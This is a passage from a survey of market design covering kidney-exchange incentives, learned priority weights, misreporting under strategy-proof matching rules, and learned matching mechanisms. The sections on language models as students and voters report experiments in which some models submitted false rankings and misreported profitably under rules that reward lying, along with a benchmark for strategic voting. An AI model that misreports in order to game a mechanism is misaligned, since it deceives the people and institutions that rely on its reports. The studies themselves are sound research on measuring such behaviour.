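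Many of these in-house transplants used kidneys wastefully. Type O patients can accept only type O kidneys, so giving one to a patient with another blood type usually means one fewer transplant overall. The National Kidney Registry, the largest platform, did this with 6.5 percent of its type O donors' kidneys, and about half of the recipients were highly sensitised patients who had few other chances. In-house exchanges did it with 22.8 percent, and almost none of those recipients were highly sensitised.

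A hospital can cause this waste while doing its best for its own patients. Suppose it has two easy-to-match pairs, each with a type A patient who is tissue-incompatible with her type O donor. If the hospital swaps the donors internally, both patients get transplants. If it registers the pairs with the platform, each patient has an 80 percent chance of a match, so the hospital can expect an average of 1.6 transplants. But the economists estimate that registering the two pairs would let the platform make almost three extra transplants.

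Withholding cannot explain why many hospitals stayed out of the Registry entirely. A hospital that cared only about its own patients would still register those it could not match itself. But only 41 percent of hospitals that did exchanges used the Registry, and small hospitals, which had the fewest chances to arrange a swap internally, were the least likely to join. Cost is a likely reason, since the Registry charged about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant, on top of extra tests and paperwork. A transplant is worth over $1 million to society, but the hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 for it, from which it must cover its own costs.

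Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the split between in-house and national exchange prevented at least 240 transplants a year, and probably closer to 500, when the national total was about 800. The typical hospital had about nine donors a year. At that scale, their model predicts 0.16 transplants per donor, compared with 0.51 at the Registry. The higher estimate assumes that hospitals' unregistered pairs resemble those on the platform, which nobody can check.

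### Points, payments and mandates

Agarwal and colleagues propose a points system that could make it worthwhile for hospitals to register easy pairs. The platform would credit each hospital with the number of extra transplants that each of its pairs or donors makes possible, and deduct one point for each transplant its patients receive. It would still try to arrange as many transplants as possible, without letting any hospital's balance fall too low.

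In their estimates, an easy pair is worth 1.34 transplants and an altruistic type O donor 1.74. A pair with a hard combination of blood types and an unsensitised patient adds only about 0.05, although such a patient had a 36 percent chance of a transplant under the existing rules. The hospital with two easy pairs would earn credit for about 2.7 transplants, more than the two it could do internally. It would receive the credit only once a transplant took place, because otherwise it could earn points by registering donors who were never going to donate.

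Platforms have tried simpler rewards. Most already gave a hospital that registered an altruistic donor a transplant for one of its unpaired patients. After 2014 the National Kidney Registry began to reward hospitals for easy pairs too, but the reward apparently didn't depend on how many transplants each pair made possible. Its *2020 Q4 NKR Quarterly Report* (2021) ranks hospitals as "liquidity contributors" and counts the match offers that resulted from their contributions.

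The federal pilot programme considered a guarantee like the one in Mix-and-Match. In a survey of transplant professionals, 57 percent said they had too little incentive to enter pairs that they could match in-house. Woodbury and Stewart, in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, describe a simulation on past data in which the software chose same-hospital matches whenever it could. Total matches fell from 890 to 852. Hospitals had rarely entered pairs that they could match themselves, so the simulation could not show how many transplants would be added if the guarantee persuaded them to start. The committee doubted that the guarantee would persuade them, and in 2015 it proposed only a modest bonus for same-hospital matches.

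Better rewards would probably recover only part of the loss. Agarwal and colleagues estimate the gain at 55 to 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond, and therefore recommend that insurers also cover the costs of using a platform. In *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2024), the US agency that runs Medicare proposed paying or charging kidney transplant hospitals based on their performance. This would give hospitals more reason to perform transplants, but not necessarily to register their easy pairs.

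Another option is to make hospitals take part. As of 2019, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada each required them to use a single national programme. Agarwal and colleagues think that two or three large platforms would be almost as efficient as one, but they warn that a mandate could backfire. Suppose a hospital can match 30 percent of its pairs at home, a platform can match 50 percent, and a transplant is worth $50,000 to the hospital. If registering a pair costs more than $10,000, the hospital prefers to arrange swaps at home. If in-house swaps are banned, it uses the platform when registration costs less than $25,000 per pair and stops doing exchanges when it costs more. A regulator could also require hospitals to register every pair, but a hospital that finds this too expensive can put less effort into finding willing donors, so that it has fewer pairs to register.

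## Learning kidney-priority weights from people's judgements

A kidney exchange often finds several sets of swaps that would each give the same number of patients a transplant. Its software chooses between them, usually with weights set by a committee. Freedman and colleagues tried to learn the weights from the public's judgements instead. They left the rest of the rule unchanged, so the experiment placed a learned value judgement inside an explicit mechanism. They presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights for real patients.

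### From comparisons to scores

The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Eighty people listed age as an attribute to consider and 10 listed it as one to ignore, though the instructions had used age as an example. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as drinking and diet, and 44 and 9 for general health unrelated to kidney disease. The researchers kept only these three attributes. Having dependants came fourth, with 18 and 5. People listed only what came to mind, so a low count does not show that they thought an attribute irrelevant.

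Each attribute then got two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Each person in a new group of 289 chose which patient in every pair should receive the only available kidney.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each profile $i$ has a score $p_i$, and that a respondent prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

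$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

This is the formula that developers use to fit reward models in RLHF, with $p_i = e^{u_i}$.

Suppose 100 people compare three patients, and 63 prefer the first to the second, 72 the first to the third, and 58 the second to the third. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can set the first patient's score to 1. The best-fitting scores for the second and third are then 0.57 and 0.40. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 percent, because two adjustable numbers cannot match these three percentages exactly.

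Freedman and colleagues fitted the scores in two ways. One gave each profile its own score. The other assumed that each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor, which is equivalent to adding weights on a logarithmic scale.

| Patient | Own score | Score from attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.132 |
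| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The published version of the last column appears to attach six of the eight values to the wrong profiles. For example, it ranks the young heavy drinker above the young cancer patient, although respondents preferred the cancer patient. The labels are corrected here, and with that correction three factors (0.29 for cancer, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.09 for age) reproduce the order of all eight profiles.

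### Scores that only break ties

A score measures how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more it matters to save her. The first patient in the table has about four times the score of the second, which means that respondents would choose her over the second about 81 percent of the time, but nobody asked them whether they would save her instead of two other people.

If the exchange simply maximised the total score, it would save one patient of the first kind rather than 14 healthy 70-year-olds who rarely drink, because 14 times 0.070 is just under 1. Freedman and colleagues prevented this by solving the problem twice. The software first finds $Q$, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. It then solves

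$$\max \sum_{c} \Big(\sum_{v \in c} w_v\Big) x_c \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c} |c|\, x_c \ge Q,$$

where $w_v$ is the score of the patient in pair $v$ and $|c|$ is the number of pairs in cycle $c$. As before, $x_c$ marks the cycles that the exchange carries out, and no pair can take part twice.

In the earlier example with four pairs, the exchange could arrange either a swap between pairs 1 and 4 or a three-way cycle of pairs 1, 2 and 3. Suppose patient 4 has a score of 1, and patients 2 and 3 have 0.070 each. The swap has the higher total score, but the constraint requires the cycle, which saves one more person.

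The constraint therefore limits the harm that a mistaken weight can do. Whether the mistake comes from a biased survey or a typing error, the exchange still plans as many transplants as it can in that round. But the constraint does not protect particular patients. If the weights undervalue a group, its members may repeatedly lose ties. The constraint also does not cover later rounds, because the matches chosen in one round affect who is left to match in the next.

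To test whether the scores would reduce the total number of matches over time, Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The exchange matched about 61.7 percent of pairs both with the scores and without them. Every profile had roughly this chance of a match without the scores, but with them the exchange matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. The other pairs usually found a match whatever their scores.

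The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The results barely changed, probably because two equally large plans often differ by only one patient, and the choice then depends only on which of the two patients ranks higher. This is reassuring, since a survey measures the order of the profiles better than the distances between them. But the similarity in results depends on the constraint. Without it, the software could pass over 14 patients to match one under the original scores, but would almost always choose the larger plan under the evenly spaced ones.

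### When people disagree

With a single set of scores, the majority's preference decides every such tie, even when a large minority disagrees. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey to estimate the distribution of opinions across the population. Whenever a new pair enters the exchange, the software draws one set of attribute weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The exchange must still plan the maximum number of transplants.

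In simulations, this method also matched about 62 percent of pairs, and it narrowed the gap between popular and unpopular profiles. The typical recipient ranked 3.24 out of eight in the opinion drawn for her donor, compared with 3.66 under a single set of scores and 4.06 with no scores. This comparison is biased towards the new method because it uses the drawn opinions to measure all three, and only the new method is designed to satisfy them. The better argument for the new method is that minority views sometimes determine the match, as they can determine the outcome when a group draws one ballot at random.

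Asking a language model instead of the public would be cheaper, but it would lose much of the disagreement among people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 choices about who should receive a kidney to models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People chose the less popular patient in 17 percent of their answers, while the models, each asked every question 60 times, did so in 0.2 to 6 percent. Some models also had different priorities from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer dependants. Fine-tuning on a small number of human answers brought the models closer to people's choices and made them more willing to express indecision, but it did not fully reproduce human uncertainty.

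### When the same person changes her answer

Freedman and colleagues surveyed each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeated some kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 52 respondents in the larger of their two studies were more than 99 percent consistent on easy cases. On three contested cases, they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time, mostly when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority.

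The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person gave the same answer on about 80 percent of all possible comparisons, and models of two different people did so on 73 percent. Some of the differences between models of the same person come from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since the figure was only 89 percent for a simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule.

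Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar instability in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*. They followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and these people changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher when that person's answers were unstable. Some people relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Their choices alone don't show whether they were tired, in which case a designer should prefer their early answers, or had worked out what they believed, in which case the later answers are better.

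Adding a measure of each person's consistency to the model does not solve this. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) reports that doing so changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, up with some methods and down with others. Pooling many people's answers makes the scores more stable, but two profiles with similar scores could still swap places if the survey were run again, and the order was what mattered in the simulations.

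### Whether reasons add up

A weighted sum may also misrepresent how people think. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about their kidney choices. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, a person might care whether a patient has any dependants but not how many, whereas a weighted sum adds the same amount for each dependant. Four people changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Freedman and colleagues' survey could not have detected thresholds, because it gave each attribute only two values.

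But a weighted sum can predict choices well even if people do not reason that way. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested a weighted sum on heart allocation in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked 26 people to compare the results of whole allocation systems instead of individual patients. In one question, the second system would prevent 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged communities would get a heart. After about 40 such questions per person, a weighted sum of six outcomes correctly predicted 75.8 percent of answers to new questions.

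Thirteen of the respondents also explained their choices in writing. The researchers gave these explanations to language models, which can represent thresholds and exceptions. The best language model predicted 79.2 percent of these people's answers, and the weighted sum predicted 82.3 percent. The difference is four answers out of 130, so the result shows no advantage for the more flexible models but does not rule one out. A weighted sum may also suit system-wide totals better than it suits a patient's attributes.

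Zilberstein and colleagues argue that people should judge outcomes, because asking them to choose between two patients confuses the goal with the means of reaching it. The kidney simulation supports this argument. Respondents who favoured younger patients did not know that the burden would fall almost entirely on older patients who were already hard to match.

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the score based on those averages. In a simulation with 2019 data, the policy achieved 95 percent of the best possible score, compared with 66 percent for the current US rules, which were not designed for this objective. Here the learned weights are the entire objective rather than a tie-breaker, so a mistake in them could change how many patients live as well as which ones.

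### Who could game the weights

The people in Freedman and colleagues' survey had nothing to gain from the result, but a real exchange would consult doctors, patients and hospitals, who would have a stake in it. The US transplant network has already used public comparisons of attributes to help set the weights for allocating lungs, and it is developing a similar system for hearts. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, warn that respondents may answer in their own interest. For example, letting hearts travel further benefits staff at small rural hospitals at the expense of staff at large urban ones. Respondents can also influence which attributes the survey includes. Averaging their weights, as Zilberstein and colleagues did, lets respondents shift the result by exaggerating,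 as it did for the parents choosing a school start time.

Once the weights are fixed, hospitals and patients can no longer change them, but they can still misreport the facts the weights apply to. Among the eight profiles, a young patient with no other health problems moves from third place to first by hiding her heavy drinking. The priority rule for two-way swaps gave patients no reason to hide a donor, but it took the order of priority as given. If that order depends partly on what patients say about themselves, they have a new reason to lie. Lying by patients and lying by survey respondents need separate safeguards, since checking medical records addresses only the first.

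Hospitals can do more than make false statements, because they also choose the treatment. In 2018 the US heart transplant rules began to give high priority to patients on a balloon pump, a device that helps the heart circulate blood. The share of patients kept on a pump until their transplant then rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. Some of them may have needed it, and a doctor may see the pump as a way to correct a crude rule that understates how ill her patient is. But the pump carries risks, including bleeding, so a hospital that uses it to gain priority may harm the patient it is trying to help.

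Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying less on attributes that hospitals can manipulate, auditing a random sample of cases, and penalizing hospitals that cannot justify the device on clinical grounds. A tie-break constraint like the one in the kidney experiment would also limit the damage, because a false report could not reduce the number of transplants planned in a round. It could still divert a kidney from the patient who would otherwise have won the tie.

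## Whether people and language models report truthfully when it is safe to

Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under a strategy-proof rule, but many people misreport anyway. Some of them get a worse place as a result, and officials who use the submitted lists to learn what people want are misled.

### Misreporting in the field and in the laboratory

The US residency match assigns new doctors to hospital training posts by a version of deferred acceptance in which the doctors propose. It is not strictly strategy-proof because it has been adjusted for special features of the medical market. But in simulations covering five years of data, no more than nine applicants a year, out of at least 20,000, could have gained by misreporting their preferences. The match's website tells applicants that it is best to rank posts truthfully, and medical schools often advise their students about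 the match.

Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 medical schools during the 2012 match, after they had submitted their ranked lists but before they knew the results. Of the 561 students he analysed, 17 percent said their list did not match their true preferences. Five percent said they had chosen it strategically, and two people said they had made a mistake. The other 11 percent gave different reasons, often that a partner or family limited where they could go. Some of these students may have ranked honestly but taken "preferences" to mean only professional ones. The 5 percent is therefore a better estimate than the 17 percent of how many misunderstood the rule, though it relies on volunteers describing their own behaviour.

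Strategic lists were more common among men than women (7 percent versus 4 percent), among students with weaker academic records, and among applicants to competitive specialties. A strategy-proof rule cannot protect people who strategise unnecessarily, though Boston's superintendent had argued that such a rule protects those who strategise badly.

Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer detected misreports without asking applicants for their true preferences. In 2014, Israeli master's programmes in psychology adopted a version of deferred acceptance in which applicants ranked funded and unfunded places at the same programme as separate options. Funding was prestigious and came with no obligations, so hardly anyone should have preferred an unfunded place. Yet *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* reports that applicants often ranked the unfunded place higher. According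 to an earlier version of the study, *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment*, the organisers had stressed in many ways that the rule was strategy-proof. This test detects only one kind of false list, so the true rate of misreporting must be higher than the study found.

Students who submit such lists can miss out on a school they prefer. Meisner (2021), in *Report-Dependent Utility and Strategy-Proofness*, cites a study of Mexican school choice by Li Chen and Juan Pereyra, in which 22 percent of students did not rank their favourite school first. Of these, 23 percent would have got into it if they had. About one student in 20 therefore missed a place at their favourite school because they did not rank it first.

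Laboratory experimenters assign participants' preferences, so they can see who misreports. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which between 30 and 70 percent of participants ranked truthfully under deferred acceptance. Two experiments with serial dictatorship, a much simpler rule, found that 40 and 60 percent did so. According to Meisner's summary, a 2021 survey of this literature by Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler found that truth-telling also varies with factors that don't affect whether honesty is best.

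People may even be more honest under a rule that sometimes rewards lying than under a strategy-proof one. Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten compared deferred acceptance with Kesten's more efficient version of it, which is not strategy-proof. They found that 45 to 55 percent of participants were truthful under deferred acceptance, compared with 65 to 70 percent under Kesten's rule.

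### Confusion or dislike of rejection

The simplest explanation is that people misunderstand the rule. They may think that, like immediate acceptance, it punishes students who aim too high. The link with weaker academic records fits this explanation. But able people with a lot at stake also misreport. Part of the evidence Meisner cites for this is *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018), which describes an online experiment with 1,714 medical students. Advice does not always help. Rees-Jones mentions an experiment in which participants advised their successors, and truth-telling declined over time.

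Meisner offers another explanation, in which people understand the rule perfectly well but dislike rejection. In his model, a student cares about which school she gets and also about how high she had ranked it. Her expected satisfaction from a list is

$$\sum_{k} p_k \big(v_k + \rho(k)\big),$$

where $p_k$ is her chance of getting the school in position $k$ on her list, $v_k$ is the value of that school to her, and $\rho(k)$ is the pleasure or disappointment of getting her $k$-th listed choice. The last term falls as $k$ rises.

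Suppose she values school A at 10 and school B at 8, has a 5 percent chance at A and is certain of a place at B. If she cares only about which school she attends, ranking A first is worth 8.1 to her and ranking B first is worth 8. Suppose getting her listed first choice also gives her extra satisfaction worth 1. Ranking A first is then worth 8.15 and ranking B first is worth 9, so she puts B first. Extra satisfaction of just over 0.1 would change her list, and the smaller her chance at A, the less extra satisfaction is needed.

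The model predicts that people tend to hide their preference for options they are unlikely to get, which is common in the data. It could also explain the Israeli lists, since an applicant who expects no funding can spare herself a rejection by not asking for it. Other economists have proposed a related model in which people rank cautiously to keep their hopes down and avoid disappointment.

If these models are right, many false lists are not mistakes. However, almost any list is consistent with the model, because for every possible ranking Meisner can construct beliefs about admission chances that make that ranking the best one to submit. A false list is therefore weak evidence for the model unless researchers also know what the student believed about her chances.

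### Obvious strategy-proofness

If confusion is the main problem, it should help to use procedures whose safety is easier to see. The economist Shengwu Li proposed a standard for this in 2017. A procedure is obviously strategy-proof if, whenever it asks a participant a question, the worst outcome she could get by being truthful is at least as good as the best outcome she could get by lying:

$$\min_{r_{-i}} f(t_i, r_{-i}) \ \succeq_{t_i}\ \max_{r_{-i}'} f(r_i', r_{-i}').$$

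Here $r_{-i}$ and $r_{-i}'$ can be any reports by the others that fit what has happened so far, and $r_i'$ is any report that departs from the truth at this question. Ordinary strategy-proofness compares telling the truth with lying while holding everyone else's reports fixed. Li's standard lets those reports differ between the two cases, so a participant in a mechanism that meets it doesn't have to work through the possibilities one by one.

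Suppose a bidder thinks a painting is worth $30. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an honest bid of $30 might win nothing, while a bid of $40 might win the painting for $5. Bidding $40 is no better than bidding $30, but she has to compare the two case by case to see this. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. She loses nothing by staying in while the price is below $30, and if she stays in beyond that, she can only win at a loss. The two auctions produce the same winner and price, but only the ascending one is obviously strategy-proof. Serial dictatorship is also obviously strategy-proof if students choose in turn, but not if they all submit lists in advance.

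Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that no procedure for finding a stable matching has this property in general. Their example, with students and schools in place of men and women, has three students and three one-seat schools:

| School | Priority order |
|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 |
| Y | 2, 3, 1 |
| Z | 3, 1, 2 |

Student 1's true ranking is Y, X, Z. Consider two things that might happen under deferred acceptance:

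- She is honest, student 2 ranks Z first and student 3 ranks Y first. Y prefers student 3, so student 1 gets X.
- She submits Z, Y, X, and the other two both rank X first and Z second. X rejects student 3, who goes to Z and displaces student 1, who gets Y.

An honest list can therefore get her X in one case, while a false list gets her Y, which she prefers, in another. The lie did not help her, because an honest list would also have got her Y in the second case, and a false one would have got her Z in the first. But she can see this only by considering each case separately. Replacing the lists with a series of questions does not solve the problem, because whoever answers the first question that matters does not yet know the others' answers. The example is symmetrical, so all three students would face the same difficulty.

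A stable procedure can still be obviously strategy-proof if the schools' priorities are similar enough. For any three students, if one school ranks them in the order 1, 2, 3, no other school can rank student 3 above student 1. A district can then ask a student with top priority at some school whether that school is her favourite among those left. If she says yes, she gets it at once, and if she says no, it stays available to her, so she risks nothing by answering truthfully. Real priorities may often fail this condition. If priorities were random and there were many schools, there would very probably be no stable procedure that was obviously strategy-proof for more than two students.

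Li found in experiments that people were truthful more often under an obviously strategy-proof version of serial dictatorship. Meisner notes that his model could also explain this kind of result, because a student who picks from the remaining schools never faces a rejection.

### What better explanations change

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski suggested that better explanations of deferred acceptance might not prevent mistakes. Later experiments partly support this. In 2024, Gonczarowski and three co-authors ran a laboratory experiment with real payments to test explanations that describe deferred acceptance through a student's menu. According to the summary in *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), participants better understood that the rule was strategy-proof, but their behaviour changed only modestly on average.

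This suggests that confusion isn't the whole explanation, since people who had learned that lying was useless should have stopped lying. They may still have disliked rejection or not trusted the rule, or they may have been able to answer questions about strategy-proofness without applying the answer to their own lists.

Wording seems to matter in auctions. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch brought people's sealed bids closer to their true values just by describing the auction as if it were an ascending one. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski mention experiments in which people were more sincere when deferred acceptance ran step by step, although that version is not obviously strategy-proof, or even strategy-proof in the ordinary sense.

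### Whether the announced rule is the one that ran

A participant who understands the proof still has to trust that the operator runs the rule it announced. In 2020, Boston's school department admitted that it had wrongly rejected dozens of students from its most prestigious schools, which select by exam. A tutor had noticed that a student's grades did not match the official admissions score. A similar error occurred in 2023 despite an external audit.

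In *Transparent matching mechanisms*, Möller (2026) asks which departures from an announced rule participants could detect. He assumes that everyone knows the priorities and sees the final matching, but each student knows only her own list. A departure goes undetected if every student can explain the result by some set of lists the others might have submitted.

Suppose student 1 has top priority at school X but prefers school Y, and student 2 has top priority at Y but prefers X. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles would both give the two students their first choices. If the operator instead assigns student 1 to X and student 2 to Y, each student can suppose that the other had the same first choice. They would discover the deception only by comparing their preference lists.

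Möller proved that an operator who announces deferred acceptance can use a different rule undetected exactly when that rule always produces stable matchings. A student can check stability by looking for a school she prefers that admitted someone with lower priority, but this check doesn't show whether the rule is strategy-proof. Student-proposing deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for students, so an operator could announce it and secretly let the schools propose instead. Students would then have a reason to lie, and no single student could detect the switch.

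In 1995, critics said that the residency match had broken its promise to use a rule that applicants could not manipulate, and Roth and the mathematician Elliott Peranson later confirmed this. Since 1998, the match has used a version in which applicants propose.

An operator who announces top trading cycles has more freedom to cheat, because a student cannot tell from her own list whether the operator skipped a trade that would have helped her. Boston's officials objected in 2005 that the trading happens behind the scenes, and Möller's result somewhat supports that objection.

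Among strategy-proof rules that are stable or efficient, only dictatorships, in which students choose one after another, make every departure from the rule detectable. In related work, Möller and Aram Grigoryan found that two participants who pool their information can expose any departure from immediate acceptance, whereas exposing a departure from deferred acceptance often requires information from everyone. Boston's old rule, immediate acceptance, was therefore easier to audit than the deferred acceptance rule that replaced it, but students could benefit from submitting false lists.

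If an auditor or a law guarantees that the operator uses a strategy-proof rule, students can detect any departure from deferred acceptance, because they can check stability themselves and no other rule is both stable and strategy-proof.

### Language models as students

People may soon let AI systems fill in such lists for them. Zhu and colleagues tested how language models rank schools in markets with four students and four one-seat schools. Each prompt gave the model its student's true ranking and her priority at each school, described deferred acceptance, and mentioned which schools most applicants seemed to favour. A school's popularity should not affect the list of a student who knows that the rule is strategy-proof.

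The models reversed 4.2 percent of pairs of schools on average, ranging from 1.0 percent for GPT-4o to 7.6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A list of four schools contains six pairs, so the average is about one reversed pair for every four lists, and as many as a quarter of the lists may have been false. Because the 4.2 percent is a share of pairs, it is not comparable with the 17 percent of medical students who said their lists were untrue.

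The researchers had chosen priorities that allow an obviously strategy-proof version, which asks one student at a time whether a particular school is her favourite among those left. None of the four models made a mistake in this version. This result covers only the questions the models had to answer, not full rankings, and they could read each answer off the ranking in the prompt. But they could also have copied that ranking under the standard version, and they sometimes changed it instead.

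Zhu and colleagues then kept the standard version and added different text to the prompt:

| Added text | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| A tree of possible acceptances and rejections | 1.7% |
| A question about where to apply after one rejection | 7.8% |
| A question about what the other students will do | 5.1% |
| A question about what the others expect this student to do | 9.1% |
| A statement that rejections do no harm | 0.2% |

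Prompting the models to think about rivals made their rankings worse on average, though Gemini's improved slightly. The statement about rejections almost eliminated errors, a much larger effect than menu explanations had on people. It began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and did not tell the models to be honest. But a model that responds to such a statement when it is true might respond the same way under immediate acceptance, where it would be false, so its honesty would depend on whether the prompt's writer is honest.

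The paper argues that the features that make a rule hard for people also make it hard for language models. Its auction results only partly support this. The ascending format helped the models, as it helps people, but in sealed-bid auctions the models bid too little on average, while people usually bid too much.

Zhu and colleagues chose four models that were already old when the paper appeared, because stronger reasoning models might not make enough mistakes to study.

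### Newer models and rules that reward lying

Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model played each of five applicants seeking places at five institutions, and every applicant knew everyone's preferences. The researchers ran each combination of rule, model, setting and set of preferences 100 times.

For the comparison with people, they reused the instructions from the experiment by Cerrone and her co-authors, and two sets of preferences under which lying can pay in Kesten's rule:

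| Rule | Truthful lists, people | Truthful lists, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
| Kesten's version | about 70% | 87% |

Unlike people, the models were more truthful under the strategy-proof rule. Under serial dictatorship they were truthful at least 99 percent of the time. Top trading cycles was an exception: it is strategy-proof, but Gemini's truth-telling rates under it were mostly between 70 and 90 percent, lower than under Kesten's version. GPT-5.2 misreported more often when the researchers described the market as a job market than as school admissions.

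In their written reasoning, the models sometimes named the rule and its best strategy, although neither was in the prompts. Some of their honesty may come from recalling textbook results, which would help less with an unfamiliar rule. GPT-5.2 is a year old, and newer models that reason before they answer may well make fewer mistakes.

High rates of truth-telling under deferred acceptance do not show that a model is honest, because an honest model and a self-interested one would submit the same list. Under immediate acceptance their lists can differ, and the models tested often misreported. Those that did usually got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under Kesten's version, their lies often backfired. Better reasoning might therefore make models more truthful under strategy-proof rules but more successful at lying under other rules.

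Voting offers a sharper test because almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a false ballot. A model that votes honestly when a false ballot would help it may be honest, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to help distinguish these cases. It contains 600 small elections under five voting rules. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to determine whether a false one would get it a better winner, which is true in half of the elections. Depending on the prompt, the model is told to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert on voting.

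The paper presents the design and some simple baselines, but no results for language models. A voter who picks ballots at random finds a profitable lie in 22 percent of the elections where one exists, and casts a pointless false ballot in 93 percent of the others. A model that votes strategically should do much better on both counts.

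## Matching rules learned by neural networks

Economists devised deferred acceptance and top trading cycles by hand and proved theorems about them. A designer can instead use a neural network as the rule. The network takes everyone's reports as input and calculates the outcome using thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce a loss, a formula that scores how bad the outcomes are. This is useful when nobody knows the best rule for a particular aim, but it leaves no written procedure to prove theorems about.

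A designer can try to make a learned matching rule strategy-proof in two ways. One is to train the network to reduce regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting, by adding it to the loss. The other is to build the network so that a participant's report cannot influence the options available to that participant.

### Adding regret to the loss

Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, trained the first neural networks for markets where both sides have preferences. Each market had four workers and four firms. By Roth's theorem, no stable rule could be strategy-proof for all eight, so the paper tested how good a compromise between stability and strategy-proofness the networks could find. The benchmarks were deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof only for the proposing side, and random serial dictatorship, which is strategy-proof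 for everyone but often unstable. Random serial dictatorship puts all eight participants in a random order and lets each one who is still unmatched choose a partner.

The network's input is 32 numbers that encode everyone's rankings, and its output is a probability for each of the 16 possible worker–firm matches. Because the outcome is a lottery, strategy-proofness requires that honesty give a worker at least as good a chance as any lie of getting her favourite firm, one of her two favourites, and so on down her list. Her regret is the largest shortfall:

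$$\text{regret}_w = \max_{r_w'}\ \max_{k}\ \big[\,P(\text{top } k \mid r_w') - P(\text{top } k \mid t_w)\,\big],$$

where "top $k$" means that she gets one of the $k$ firms she truly likes best, $t_w$ is her honest report, $r_w'$ is a false one, and everyone else's reports stay fixed. If honesty gives her a 50 percent chance of one of her two favourites and some lie gives her 60 percent, her regret is at least 0.1.

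Instability has its own measure. For every worker and firm, it multiplies the amount the worker could expect to gain from a match with that firm by the amount the firm could expect to gain from a match with her. The product is zero unless both would gain. Training then minimises

$$\lambda \cdot \text{instability} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{regret},$$

averaged over randomly generated markets. The designer chooses $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, to set the balance.

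To calculate regret, the program tries every false ranking a participant could submit. Each ranking orders four partners and the option of staying single, so there are only 120 possible rankings. With ten partners there would be almost 40 million, and Ravindranath and colleagues name this search as the main obstacle to larger markets.

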